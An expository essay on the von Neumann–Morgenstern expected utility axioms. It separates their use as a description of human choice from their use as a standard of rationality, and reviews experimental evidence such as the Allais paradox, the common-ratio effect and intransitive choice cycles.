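# The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as a model of people and as a standard for rational agents: what evidence each claim needs

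## The axioms, the theorem and the two claims

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published an early version of them in 1944, along with a theorem. The theorem is that an agent whose preferences meet the conditions chooses between gambles as if it assigned each outcome a number and maximized the expected value of that number. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities, and the account of choice based on them expected utility theory.

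Economists have used the theory to describe how people behave when they face risk, while philosophers and statisticians have used it to work out how a rational agent would behave. "The VNM axioms are wrong" can therefore mean that people do not choose as the axioms describe, or that a perfectly rational agent need not choose that way. An experiment in which most subjects break an axiom clearly supports the first criticism. It is much less clear whether it supports the second, and showing that it does takes a further argument.

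### Lotteries and preferences

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. The outcomes need not be sums of money, so crossing a busy street or applying for a job is also a lottery. A certain outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, defines lotteries recursively: every outcome is a lottery, and so is every probability distribution over finitely many lotteries. The prize in one lottery can therefore be another lottery.

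This makes it possible to mix lotteries. For two lotteries p and r and a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)r gives the agent p with probability λ and r with probability 1 − λ. Suppose p is an even chance of $100 or nothing, and r is nothing for sure. If you toss a fair coin to decide between them, you have a one-in-four chance of $100. The theory treats this two-stage procedure as the same lottery as a single ticket with a one-in-four chance of $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists this as a technical assumption of the theorem, separate from the four axioms. The assumption still rules out some preferences, since someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws would care about the difference.

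The notation p ≽ q means that the agent finds p at least as good as q. The agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≽ q holds but q ≽ p does not. The agent is indifferent between p and q, written p ~ q, when both hold.

Many economists hold the "revealed preference" view, on which to prefer p is simply to choose it or be disposed to choose it. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. This disagreement matters as early as the first axiom.

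### The four axioms

Completeness is the condition that the agent can compare any two lotteries: for all p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both. This looks harmless when the options are two investment portfolios, but less so when they are two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the same encyclopedia entry. Having no answer there does not make a person indifferent. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) suggested testing for indifference by attaching an arbitrarily small bonus to one of the options, which an indifferent person will then choose. Someone who cannot compare literacy with long life may well remain undecided after the bonus is added. Such a person violates completeness if preferences are judgments, but satisfies it if preferences are just choices, because they eventually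 choose one option or the other.

Transitivity requires that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. A buyer who compares cars by whatever feature stands out in each pair can violate it. Suppose speed stands out between A and B, and B is at least as fast. Safety stands out between B and C, and C is at least as safe. Looks stand out between A and C, and A is better-looking. The buyer finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet prefers A to C. Defenders of transitivity respond with money pumps, which are series of trades that would be certain to leave such a buyer worse off, or argue that a full description of each car would remove the cycle.

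Continuity requires that if an agent ranks three lotteries p ≽ q ≽ r, there is some probability α at which the agent is indifferent between q and the mixture αp + (1 − α)r. This means no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that many people who deny they would accept any risk of death for $10 would probably still cross the road for a dropped $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of a fatal accident. In this example, p is being $10 better off on the far side, q is staying put, and r is being killed by a car.

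Independence is the most disputed of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) states it as follows: for any lotteries p, q and r and any λ above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r. Suppose you prefer a weekend in Lisbon to a weekend in Oslo. Two raffles each offer a one-in-ten chance of a weekend away and otherwise a box of chocolates, and they differ only in the city. Independence implies that you prefer the Lisbon raffle, and that you would still prefer it if the chocolates in both raffles were replaced with a bicycle, or with nothing.

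The case for the axiom rests on a difference between lotteries and ordinary bundles of goods. In a bundle, a third item often changes a preference: someone who prefers red wine to white may switch when the meal is fish, because they will have the wine and the fish together. In the lottery, whoever wins the weekend in Oslo does not get the chocolates, so it is hard to see how the chocolates could make Oslo more attractive. But perhaps they could, because an outcome that never happens can still affect how a person feels about the one that does, as when someone who ends up with nothing knows they could have had a sure prize. The best-known problem for independence, a pair of choice problems that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, has this form.

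Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence condition. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, credit its recognition to four people working in the late 1940s: Norman Dalkey, John Nash, Herman Rubin and Jacob Marschak. It reached print in 1950, in Nash's paper on bargaining and in Marschak's *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*. Fishburn and Wakker report that its absence from the original book caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud resolved the matter in 1952. The original axioms dealt with abstract "utilities", each standing for a whole class of equally good prospects. Mixing two such classes requires assuming that swapping a prospect for an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good. That assumption is part of independence, and it was implicit in the notation.

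### The sure-thing principle

In a lottery, the probabilities are given. Savage wanted a theory for people who have to rely on their own estimates, so his options, which he called acts, attach outcomes to states of the world and carry no probabilities. His counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage knew of no other principle for decisions, apart from logic and possibly the ordering of preferences, "that finds such ready acceptance".

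The story is only loose motivation, and the formal postulate reads a little differently. Let E be some event, and consider four acts:

| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent choosing between f and g gets Z either way if E fails, so the choice should depend only on X and Y. The same is true of f′ and g′, where the shared outcome is W. An agent who finds f at least as good as g must therefore find f′ at least as good as g′. In general, the agent should ignore states in which two options give the same result. This condition resembles the one illustrated by the raffles, with Z and W in place of the chocolates and the bicycle. For choices with known probabilities the two conditions are equivalent, although Fishburn and Wakker warn that the equivalence is less elementary than some writers have thought.

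### What the theorem proves

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent finds p at least as good as q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility:

EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

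Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x under lottery p, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the utility numbers come from. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. To find u(Bangkok), we compare a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between them. If that happens at 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

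That one answer settles comparisons you have never considered. Suppose someone offers you a choice between

- an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, and
- a 70 percent chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise.

The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, so you should turn out to prefer the gamble on Bangkok. The axioms give the same result without using utilities, through a small version of the theorem's proof. Continuity guaranteed that some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be as good to you as Bangkok, and you reported 3/4. By independence, you can replace Bangkok in the second gamble with that lottery, which gives a 52.5 percent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Independence also implies that you prefer this to a 50 percent chance of Cardiff, because you prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. By transitivity, you therefore prefer the gamble on Bangkok to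 the even chance of Cardiff. If you had named 0.6 instead of 3/4, the gamble on Bangkok would have had an expected utility of 0.42, and you would have preferred the even chance.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The two gambles then score 3 and 3.1, in the same order as before. The theorem fixes everything about the scale except its zero and its unit, so you can convert any scale that represents your preferences into any other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as you would to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

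More drastic changes are not allowed, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60 percent chance of rain. If a wet walk has utility 0, a dry walk with the umbrella 5, and a dry walk without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Changing the utilities to 2, 4 and 8 keeps the three walks in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The order of the options changes because the gaps between utilities reflect how much risk the agent would take to get from one outcome to another.

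They record nothing else, however. A VNM utility is not an amount of pleasure or money, and nobody can use it to show that Cardiff means more to one traveler than to another. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper would be foolish to. The average winnings are 10,000 ducats for both, but if each extra ducat matters less than the one before, the rich man who buys and the pauper who declines can both be maximizing expected utility. So caution about money does not by itself break any axiom, and a single choice between two lotteries almost never does. Showing that no utility function fits takes a pattern across several choices.

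### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that any actual agent satisfies the four axioms. It proves what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy them, and finding out which agents have such preferences requires observation.

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone should satisfy the axioms. Obeying the expected utility rule is equivalent to satisfying them, so rationality requires the rule if and only if it requires every axiom. A defender of the rule therefore has to explain why the axioms are requirements of rationality. LessWrong's page skips this step. It correctly states the result as one about how preferences can be represented, but then adds in parentheses that rational decision making is therefore decision making by the best average case. That conclusion also needs the premise that rationality requires satisfying the axioms, which the theorem doesn't prove.

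The theorem is also limited to lotteries whose probabilities are given. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has weather statistics at best, and must judge how far they apply to that mountain on that day. Savage tried to cover such cases with a theory that derives the agent's probabilities and utilities together from preferences among acts.

### The descriptive claim and the normative claim

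The descriptive claim is that people's choices satisfy the axioms, either exactly or closely enough to predict what they will do. People can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything, so the claim is compatible with many accounts of how they make decisions. The normative claim is that an agent who violates the axioms is to that extent irrational. It concerns how an agent's preferences fit together, so a rational agent may still want wealth, holiness or a quiet life.

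Savage drew the distinction for his own postulates by comparing them to logic. Logic can be read as a rough psychological theory that people believe whatever follows from their other beliefs. That theory is useful but often false, and logic is mainly valuable for catching inconsistencies. Savage thought the same of his postulates, calling them "crude and shallow" as an empirical theory and using them chiefly to check his own decisions for consistency. He admitted that he could do little to persuade someone who makes few mistakes in logic but rejects the postulates as contrary to taste. He could only report that when he catches himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels much the same discomfort as he does over a contradiction in his beliefs, and finds it easy to give up one of the three preferences.

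Statements of the normative claim usually refer to an ideal agent, one without limits of memory, attention or calculation. The idealization is severe. In Savage's example, a person who believed everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics could recite the ten-thousandth digit of π. Savage also conceded that no human could plan a picnic by his theory while considering every contingency. The ideal agent is used to state what rationality requires when such limits are set aside. It has no special wisdom about what to want, and describing it does not imply that anybody will come to resemble it.

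The two claims are logically independent, so a person can consistently hold either one, both or neither. A norm can be correct even if people commonly violate it, just as the rules of arithmetic are correct even though people often make mistakes in long division. A regularity in behavior can also be real without being a requirement of rationality. For example, nearly everyone prefers sweet food to bitter, but a person who doesn't is unusual without being irrational.

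Someone who holds both claims thinks that people are generally rational agents and that rational agents maximize expected utility. This view is natural for an economist who wants one theory both to describe people and to set a standard for rational choice. Marschak came close to it in 1950, when he proposed completing the economists' theory of assets with a fourth postulate on rational choice, so that utility becomes the quantity whose expectation "the rational man" maximizes. If that theory is supposed to fit actual investors, then they must be rational in this sense.

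Someone who accepts only the normative claim regards people's departures from the axioms as mistakes. This was roughly Savage's position, and it remains common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility still has wide support as a normative model, although researchers no longer generally accept it as an adequate description. The encyclopedia's entry on normative theories separates the two claims in the same way, acknowledging that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations but saying that this "does not settle" how people should decide.

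Accepting only the descriptive claim is coherent, though this position has fewer obvious defenders. An economist might find that expected utility predicts the trades in some market very well and also think that a trader who gave extra weight to the worst case would be just as reasonable. On that view, the axioms would describe how traders in that market behave without setting a standard for rational choice.

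The remaining critics reject both claims. One of them, Shafer (1986), also objects to separating the claims in the first place. Three decades of research had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates, but many theorists thought this irrelevant to a normative argument. *Savage Revisited* replies that Savage's argument relies heavily on assumptions the experiments had refuted. This does not make the two claims logically dependent, since one could still accept the norm on other grounds. But if Shafer is right, Savage's argument has empirical premises, and facts about people can weaken it without contradicting the norm.

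### Sliding from one claim to the other

A 2016 exchange on an online forum shows how quickly people conflate the two claims. One participant had been skeptical about using utility functions to handle risk. Another asked whether the skeptic was disputing that a rational agent should maximize expected utility, or that anyone can write down a utility function accurate enough to capture our attitudes to risk. The skeptic disputed both, replying that the VNM theorem establishes that a certain function exists, on assumptions that need not hold in real life, but offers no "formulation of rational behavior".

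The questioner then asked which axiom was at fault. The skeptic refused to answer, comparing the question to hearing that an orange is not an apple and asking what kind of apples the speaker dislikes. The questioner responded with an example in which one can name the axiom that fails. The axioms for the natural numbers suit the number of beer steins a person owns but not the amount of beer the person drinks, because you cannot reach every quantity of beer by counting up from zero. The questioner asked which axiom similarly fails for rational behavior. The skeptic answered that rational behavior, in the sense of choosing effective means to one's ends, has nothing to do with the VNM axioms, and that "in particular" they are a poor model of human decision-making outside toy examples.

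The skeptic uses the words "in particular" to present a descriptive point, that the axioms fit people badly, as a special case of a point about rationality. Someone who thinks people are often irrational could accept the descriptive point and still hold that rational agents should satisfy the axioms.

The skeptic did have the beginnings of a better argument. Having consistent preferences and taking the means to one's ends seem different, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the relation between them as a puzzle, since there are many ways to be consistent and surely not all of them serve a person's true ends. But this shows at most that satisfying the axioms is not enough for rationality, not that a rational agent may break one. Because the theorem holds in both directions, anyone who thinks a rational agent's preferences may fail to fit any utility function has to give up at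 least one axiom as a requirement, so the question was fair. The skeptic could have answered it for people by naming independence and citing Allais. An answer for rational agents needed a case in which somebody with unlimited powers of calculation has good reason to break an axiom, and the skeptic did not offer one.

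## The view that the axioms model how people choose

Economists' original case for using the VNM axioms as a model of people did not assume that anyone calculates expected utilities. Experiments later found patterns of choice that violate the axioms. How much those patterns count against the descriptive claim depends on whether the claim is that people follow the axioms exactly or only that the axioms predict choices well enough.

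### A scale for measuring preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* as part of a method of measurement. They were studying situations, such as bargaining or competition between a few firms, in which each person's result depends on what the others do. To treat these mathematically, they needed a number for what each result is worth to each participant. Most economists of the time accepted that a person can rank outcomes but doubted that numbers attached to them meant more than the ranking.

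Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that people's choices between gambles reveal more than their rankings do. The holiday example used this method. Your choices between a sure trip to Bangkok and gambles on Cardiff or Amsterdam showed where Bangkok lies between the other two in your preferences, without anyone asking how strongly you feel about any of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the economics of their day to the early study of heat, when people could tell which of two bodies was warmer but had no thermometer.

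The method works only on people whose preferences have the right structure, and von Neumann and Morgenstern treated whether people have such preferences as an empirical matter. They called it "a question of fact" whether a person can compare any two alternatives, and granted that it might be more realistic to allow for pairs a person cannot compare. They also asked whether the axioms overlook the pleasure or displeasure of gambling itself. They replied that they had "practically defined" utility as the quantity whose expected value counts, and that a separate taste for gambling would need a more refined psychology than economists then had. They also considered the objection that ordinary people don't measure their utilities and are somewhat vague about what they are doing. They answered that people are just as vague about heat and light, which physicists had to measure anyway.

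Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, concludes that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not mean the axioms as conditions that people ought to meet, and that others proposed this reading later. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own book is not quite as clear, because its stated goal is to find the principles that define "rational behavior" in an economy. But they planned to derive the general features of economic behavior from those principles, and the result describes a real economy only if its participants roughly follow them.

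### Insurance, lottery tickets and "as if"

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage made the descriptive claim explicit in a 1948 paper. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) examines that paper in detail. Among other things, Friedman and Savage wanted to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, buying insurance makes sense but accepting even a fair gamble does not. The English economist Alfred Marshall had earlier concluded that people do not maximize utility when they face risk. Friedman and Savage kept the assumption that people maximize utility and dropped the assumption that extra money always matters less.

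A made-up example shows how this works. A person worth $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of losing a $50,000 cabin to fire, and can insure it for $600. The same person can pay $600 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $500,000. The insurance and the ticket each pay back $500 on average, so both purchases lose money on average. Now suppose the person's utilities are as follows:

| Wealth | Utility |
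|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 |
| $99,400 | 99.2 |
| $100,000 | 100 |
| $599,400 | 1,000 |

Going without insurance has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99, less than the certain 99.2 after paying the premium. The lottery ticket has an expected utility of 0.999 × 99.2 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 100.1, more than the 100 from keeping the money. The person therefore buys both the insurance and the ticket. An extra $1,000 is worth about 2 units on average below $99,400, 1.3 units just below $100,000 and 1.8 units above that, so the utility curve flattens and then steepens again.

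Friedman and Savage expected most readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They replied that they were claiming only that, in a particular class of decisions, people behave as if they knew the odds and compared expected utilities, whether or not they consciously calculate. The only test they accepted was whether the hypothesis predicts those decisions accurately enough for the purpose at hand. People's accounts of how they decide therefore can't refute it; only their choices can.

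Friedman and Savage's joint explanation of insurance and gambling was a real achievement but a weak test of the axioms, because they chose the shape of the utility curve to fit facts they already knew. (In 1952 they added a separate argument from the axioms' intuitive appeal.) A better test needs several related choices, and Starmer points out that daily life rarely provides them. Someone who has seen a shopper choose a over b and b over c can check transitivity only if the shopper also faces a choice between a and c. To test the axioms properly, researchers usually have to set up the choices on purpose.

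### Allais's two problems

The prizes in Allais's 1953 problems were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters turned into $1 million and $5 million. In the first problem, you choose between

- A: $1 million for certain, and
- B: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.

In the second problem, you choose between

- C: an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing, and
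- D: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A in the first problem, because even a small risk of missing out on a million dollars seems foolish. They choose D in the second, where the chances of winning look nearly the same and one prize is five times as large. No utility function over amounts of money allows both choices. For an expected utility maximizer, preferring A to B means that

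u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.89 u(1M) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1M) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(5M) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1M) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1M),

which is the reverse of the earlier inequality. The utilities themselves don't matter here. A miser and a spendthrift get the same contradiction.

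The two problems have the same structure as the raffles for a weekend away. A and B share an 89 percent chance of $1 million. Replacing it in both with an 89 percent chance of nothing produces C and D, so by independence the preference should not change. Economists also call the Allais pattern the common-consequence effect, after the outcome the options share.

Lim and Strzalecki (2026) point out in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that a computer program that checked the two Allais choices against each axiom in turn would find no violation. Independence, as they state it, links a choice between two lotteries to the choice between mixtures of them. Here the two underlying lotteries are $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and the subject has not been asked to choose between them. Whichever the subject chose, one of the two Allais choices would violate independence.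 The Allais choices therefore conflict with what the axioms jointly imply, but they do not show which of them violates independence.

Allais presented his problems as a thought experiment. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave a pair of such problems to 29 subjects, and 17 of them made the Allais choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### The common-ratio effect

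Allais proposed a second kind of problem, in which the experimenter scales down all the chances of winning by the same factor. The standard version comes from Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their rival to expected utility. In one problem, subjects chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. In the other, they chose between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Lim and Strzalecki report that 20 percent of subjects chose the gamble on 4,000 in the first problem and 65 percent in the second.

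If we set the utility of nothing at 0, preferring the sure 3,000 means u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000), so the same person should also prefer a 25 percent chance of 3,000 to a 20 percent chance of 4,000. In the first problem, 80 percent took the safer option, and in the second, 65 percent took the riskier one. If the same people answered both, at least 45 percent must have made both choices. The exact share is unknown because the raw data are lost.

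### Other explanations of the same choices

A pair of choices like these counts against the axioms only if several other explanations fail. One is indifference. Someone who finds A and B exactly equal, and so also C and D, can pick A and D without violating the axioms. In fact, any set of choices is compatible with expected utility if the person is indifferent between all the options. Experimenters can test for indifference with Savage's small bonus, or by looking at how often each combination of choices occurs. Expected utility forbids two combinations, A with D and B with C, for anyone who isn't indifferent. Indifferent people who picked at random would choose these two about equally often.

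*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) compiles data from 81 experiments that allow this comparison. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk with 236 subjects, 43.6 percent chose A and D, and only 6.8 percent chose B and C. Random picking does not produce a difference that large.

Subjects may also disbelieve the stated probabilities. Suppose someone suspects that B has a 5 percent chance of paying nothing, not 1 percent, and so an 85 percent chance of paying $1 million, not 89 percent, but accepts the other figures. If u(0) = 0, u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 1.3, then B has an expected utility of 0.13 + 0.85 = 0.98, so they prefer A, which has 1. They also prefer D, which has 0.13, to C, which has 0.11. This person makes the Allais choices while maximizing expected utility on the probabilities they believe.

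The derivation also assumes that the outcomes are only amounts of money. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be a worse outcome than winning nothing in a gamble that was likely to fail anyway. If so, u(0) stands for a different utility in each problem, and the contradiction disappears. Theorists disagree about whether outcomes may be described this finely. The Allais choices still refute the version of the theory that most economists use, in which utility depends on money alone.

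### Random error

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same problem twice, so any realistic version of the descriptive claim has to allow for mistakes. A common model in experimental economics adds a random amount to each option's expected utility and assumes that the person picks the option with the higher total. In this model, mistakes become more common as the options get closer in expected utility.

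Under this model, a common-ratio effect can appear even if everyone has expected utility preferences. Suppose every subject prefers the safer option in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, and 90 percent actually choose it in the first. Scaling down the chances makes the difference in expected utility a quarter as large in the second problem, so with typical assumptions about the noise, only about 63 percent choose the safer option there. If the mistakes are independent, 33 percent of subjects (0.90 × 0.37) will choose the safer option only in the first problem, which is the common-ratio pattern, and 6 percent (0.10 × 0.63) will choose it only in the second. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for a systematic violation of independence.

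If all the subjects have the same utilities, noise of this kind can shrink a majority but not reverse it, because the safer option remains better in both problems. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, most subjects chose the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other, so this simple model does not explain their result.

Lim and Strzalecki propose a test that avoids the difficulty. They keep Kahneman and Tversky's second problem but replace the 80 percent gamble in the first with a 20 percent chance of 4,000, a 75 percent chance of 3,000 and a 5 percent chance of nothing. The difference in expected utility between the options is then the same in both problems. People who maximize expected utility, but with equally large random errors in both problems, should therefore choose the option with a 20 percent chance of 4,000 equally often in each. If the people tested don't,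 this kind of random error can't be the reason.

In Allais's problems, A and B differ in expected utility by 0.11 u(1M) − 0.10 u(5M) − 0.01 u(0), and C and D differ by the same amount. The noise model therefore predicts that the two forbidden combinations will be equally common, but in Conlisk's experiment one was six times as common as the other. A defender could still say that people make more mistakes when neither option is certain, but that requires a more complicated theory of error.

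### Cycles

The argument about error matters even more for transitivity. In 1969 Tversky tested transitivity with five gambles that ran in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. He expected people to ignore the slight difference in odds between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize. Between the two ends of the series, the difference in odds would be too big to ignore, so they would choose the better chance, completing a cycle. Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session and had them choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. He counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student chose more often, and by that standard several of them had cyclic preferences.

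Critics later objected to this way of counting. Suppose a student's tastes shift from day to day among three equally common rankings, a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. The student chooses a over b two thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a. The majority choices form a cycle, although the student had a transitive ranking every day. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed Tversky's data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that experimenters should test directly whether a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices, and found that it usually could.

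People can still fail such a test. Someone whose ranking is transitive at every moment, and who chooses a over b 90 percent of the time and b over c equally often, must choose a over c at least 80 percent of the time. But the test is weaker than Tversky's, and the critics' account keeps transitivity only by letting a person's ranking change, whereas the axioms describe a single stable preference ordering.

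Other researchers think the evidence for cycles is good. Starmer calls cyclical choice a robust and fairly general phenomenon, citing experiments from around 1990 as well as Tversky's, and reports finding strong evidence in 1999 for an unusual kind of cycle that prospect theory predicts. *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Honda and Sun, 2024) describes a more recent result by Dembo and colleagues, who separated the ways their subjects departed from expected utility. For the vast majority of subjects, violations of independence mattered less than failures to rank options consistently or to respect stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome a higher chance. If this result holds up more widely, researchers have focused too much on independence.

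### How robust the patterns are

The Allais pattern is far from universal. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, report the totals for both of Allais's problems. They count an effect as present when one forbidden combination clearly outnumbers the other:

| | Designs | Usual pattern | No clear pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 38 | 27 | 16 |
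| Common ratio | 143 | 85 | 43 | 15 |

How often people show the Allais pattern depends on how the experimenter sets up the problems. The pattern is more likely with very large hypothetical prizes, and when the middle prize is close to the top one, as with the 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds in one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. It is less likely when the experimenter describes the options as gambles in two stages. It also depends on how the riskier options divide the probability they take from the middle prize. In Allais's problems, both riskier options take 11 percentage points from the middle prize, and move 10 of them to the top prize and only one to nothing. As a result, the chances of winning in the second problem are 10 and 11 percent, which people may treat as equal. In experiments that split the probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, the pattern tends to reverse.

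Violations of expected utility can be rare when the stakes are small. In a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 4 of 79 subjects violated it when the prizes were small and hypothetical, and 6 of 74 did when they were small and real. Blavatskyy and colleagues remark that a theory that fits nine out of ten subjects is remarkably successful, although other researchers might cite the same experiment as confirming the Allais paradox.

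These findings help expected utility less than the word "fragile" suggests. People who choose B and C violate the theory just as much as people who choose A and D, so the 16 reversed designs are also evidence against it. Systematic departures in one direction or the other appear in 54 of the 81 common-consequence designs and 100 of the 143 common-ratio designs. The effect of presentation is also a problem for the theory, which treats a two-stage gamble and the equivalent single-stage one as the same lottery. The surveys do undermine the idea that people deviate from expected utility in one fixed way, and they show that how often people deviate depends heavily on the kind of choice they face.

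### Choices between random lotteries

Experimenters who design special problems can appear to be looking for failures of the axioms, so some have let a computer draw the lotteries at random. The largest dataset of choices between pairs of lotteries, choices13k, was built this way. Lim and Strzalecki searched it for violations of expected utility and found none.

They also proved that if a computer draws prizes from a continuous range, then with probability 1 some utility function will fit all of a subject's choices, whatever they are. The theory allows any utility function, so we are free to choose a utility for each new prize. Suppose a subject first chooses between lotteries with prizes of $17.20 and $41.35, and then between lotteries with prizes of $8.90 and $63.15. The second choice involves new prizes, so we can choose their utilities to fit the answer. Real experiments round their prizes,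 which could in principle produce choices that no utility function fits, but this never happened in choices13k. A subject who answered by tossing a coin would also have passed, as long as repeated questions got the same answer.

The data become informative if we add the assumption that more money is always better. Each subject answered each question five times, and Lim and Strzalecki first treated the more frequent answer as the subject's preference. Of the 2,035 subjects who faced questions on which a violation was possible, 414 (about 20 percent) violated this stronger theory. When they used only questions that a subject had answered the same way all five times, the figure fell to 92 of 1,024 (9 percent). Some of the drop may come from removing careless answers, but the restriction also leaves fewer questions on which a subject could fail. Adding the assumption that each extra dollar matters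 less than the one before raised the share of violators to 41 percent with the first method and 31 percent with the second.

Neither assumption is part of the VNM axioms. But the Allais and common-ratio patterns conflict with expected utility for any utility function. Experimenters find these patterns only by using the same few prizes in carefully matched problems.

### When a model is a poor one

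One robust pattern of violations is enough to refute the claim that people satisfy the axioms exactly. People's choices in Allais's problems with large hypothetical prizes show such a pattern, at least if outcomes are amounts of money. Friedman and Savage made the weaker claim that expected utility predicts certain decisions well enough, and a counterexample doesn't settle that. To show that the theory is a poor model of those decisions, critics need a rival theory that predicts them better.

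Expected utility and its rivals have to be compared on choices that were not used to fit them. Most rivals include expected utility as a special case, so they can always fit known choices at least as well. Prospect theory, for example, replaces each probability with a weight, and it can accommodate the Allais choices if the 1 percent chance of winning nothing gets a weight above 1 percent. A fair test is to estimate each theory's utilities and any weights from some of a person's choices, then use them to predict the rest. If the extra flexibility has only captured noise, the more complicated theory will predict worse.

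Rival theories also have difficulty explaining how people choose. Honda and Sun describe the evidence for the later, rank-dependent version of prospect theory as mixed, and give a case it cannot explain. Two lotteries each have a 90 percent chance of paying nothing. Otherwise, one pays $150, and the other is equally likely to pay $100 or $200. A person might prefer the riskier lottery but switch to the safer one if both lotteries paid $90 instead of nothing. Honda and Sun found reversals of this type in an experiment. Expected utility also rules them out, since changing an outcome that both lotteries share should not affect the choice between them. Others have found similar problems for theories that replace independence with a weaker condition.

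Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared theories in this way in 2021, using their choices13k dataset. They trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to predict the choices, and restricted some networks to the form of a particular theory. The expected utility networks predicted new choices less accurately than those with prospect theory's probability weights, and networks that let the value of one gamble depend on the other were more accurate than both.

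Lim and Strzalecki's theorem implies that the axioms alone predict nothing about a prize that a person has never faced. The expected utility networks therefore also needed a utility curve, and they used the same one for everybody. Their errors could come from that shared curve even if every subject satisfied the axioms. However, a model with a shared curve is often the practical option for an economist forecasting what a population will choose, and the rival models did predict better for that purpose.

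## The view that the axioms bind every rational agent

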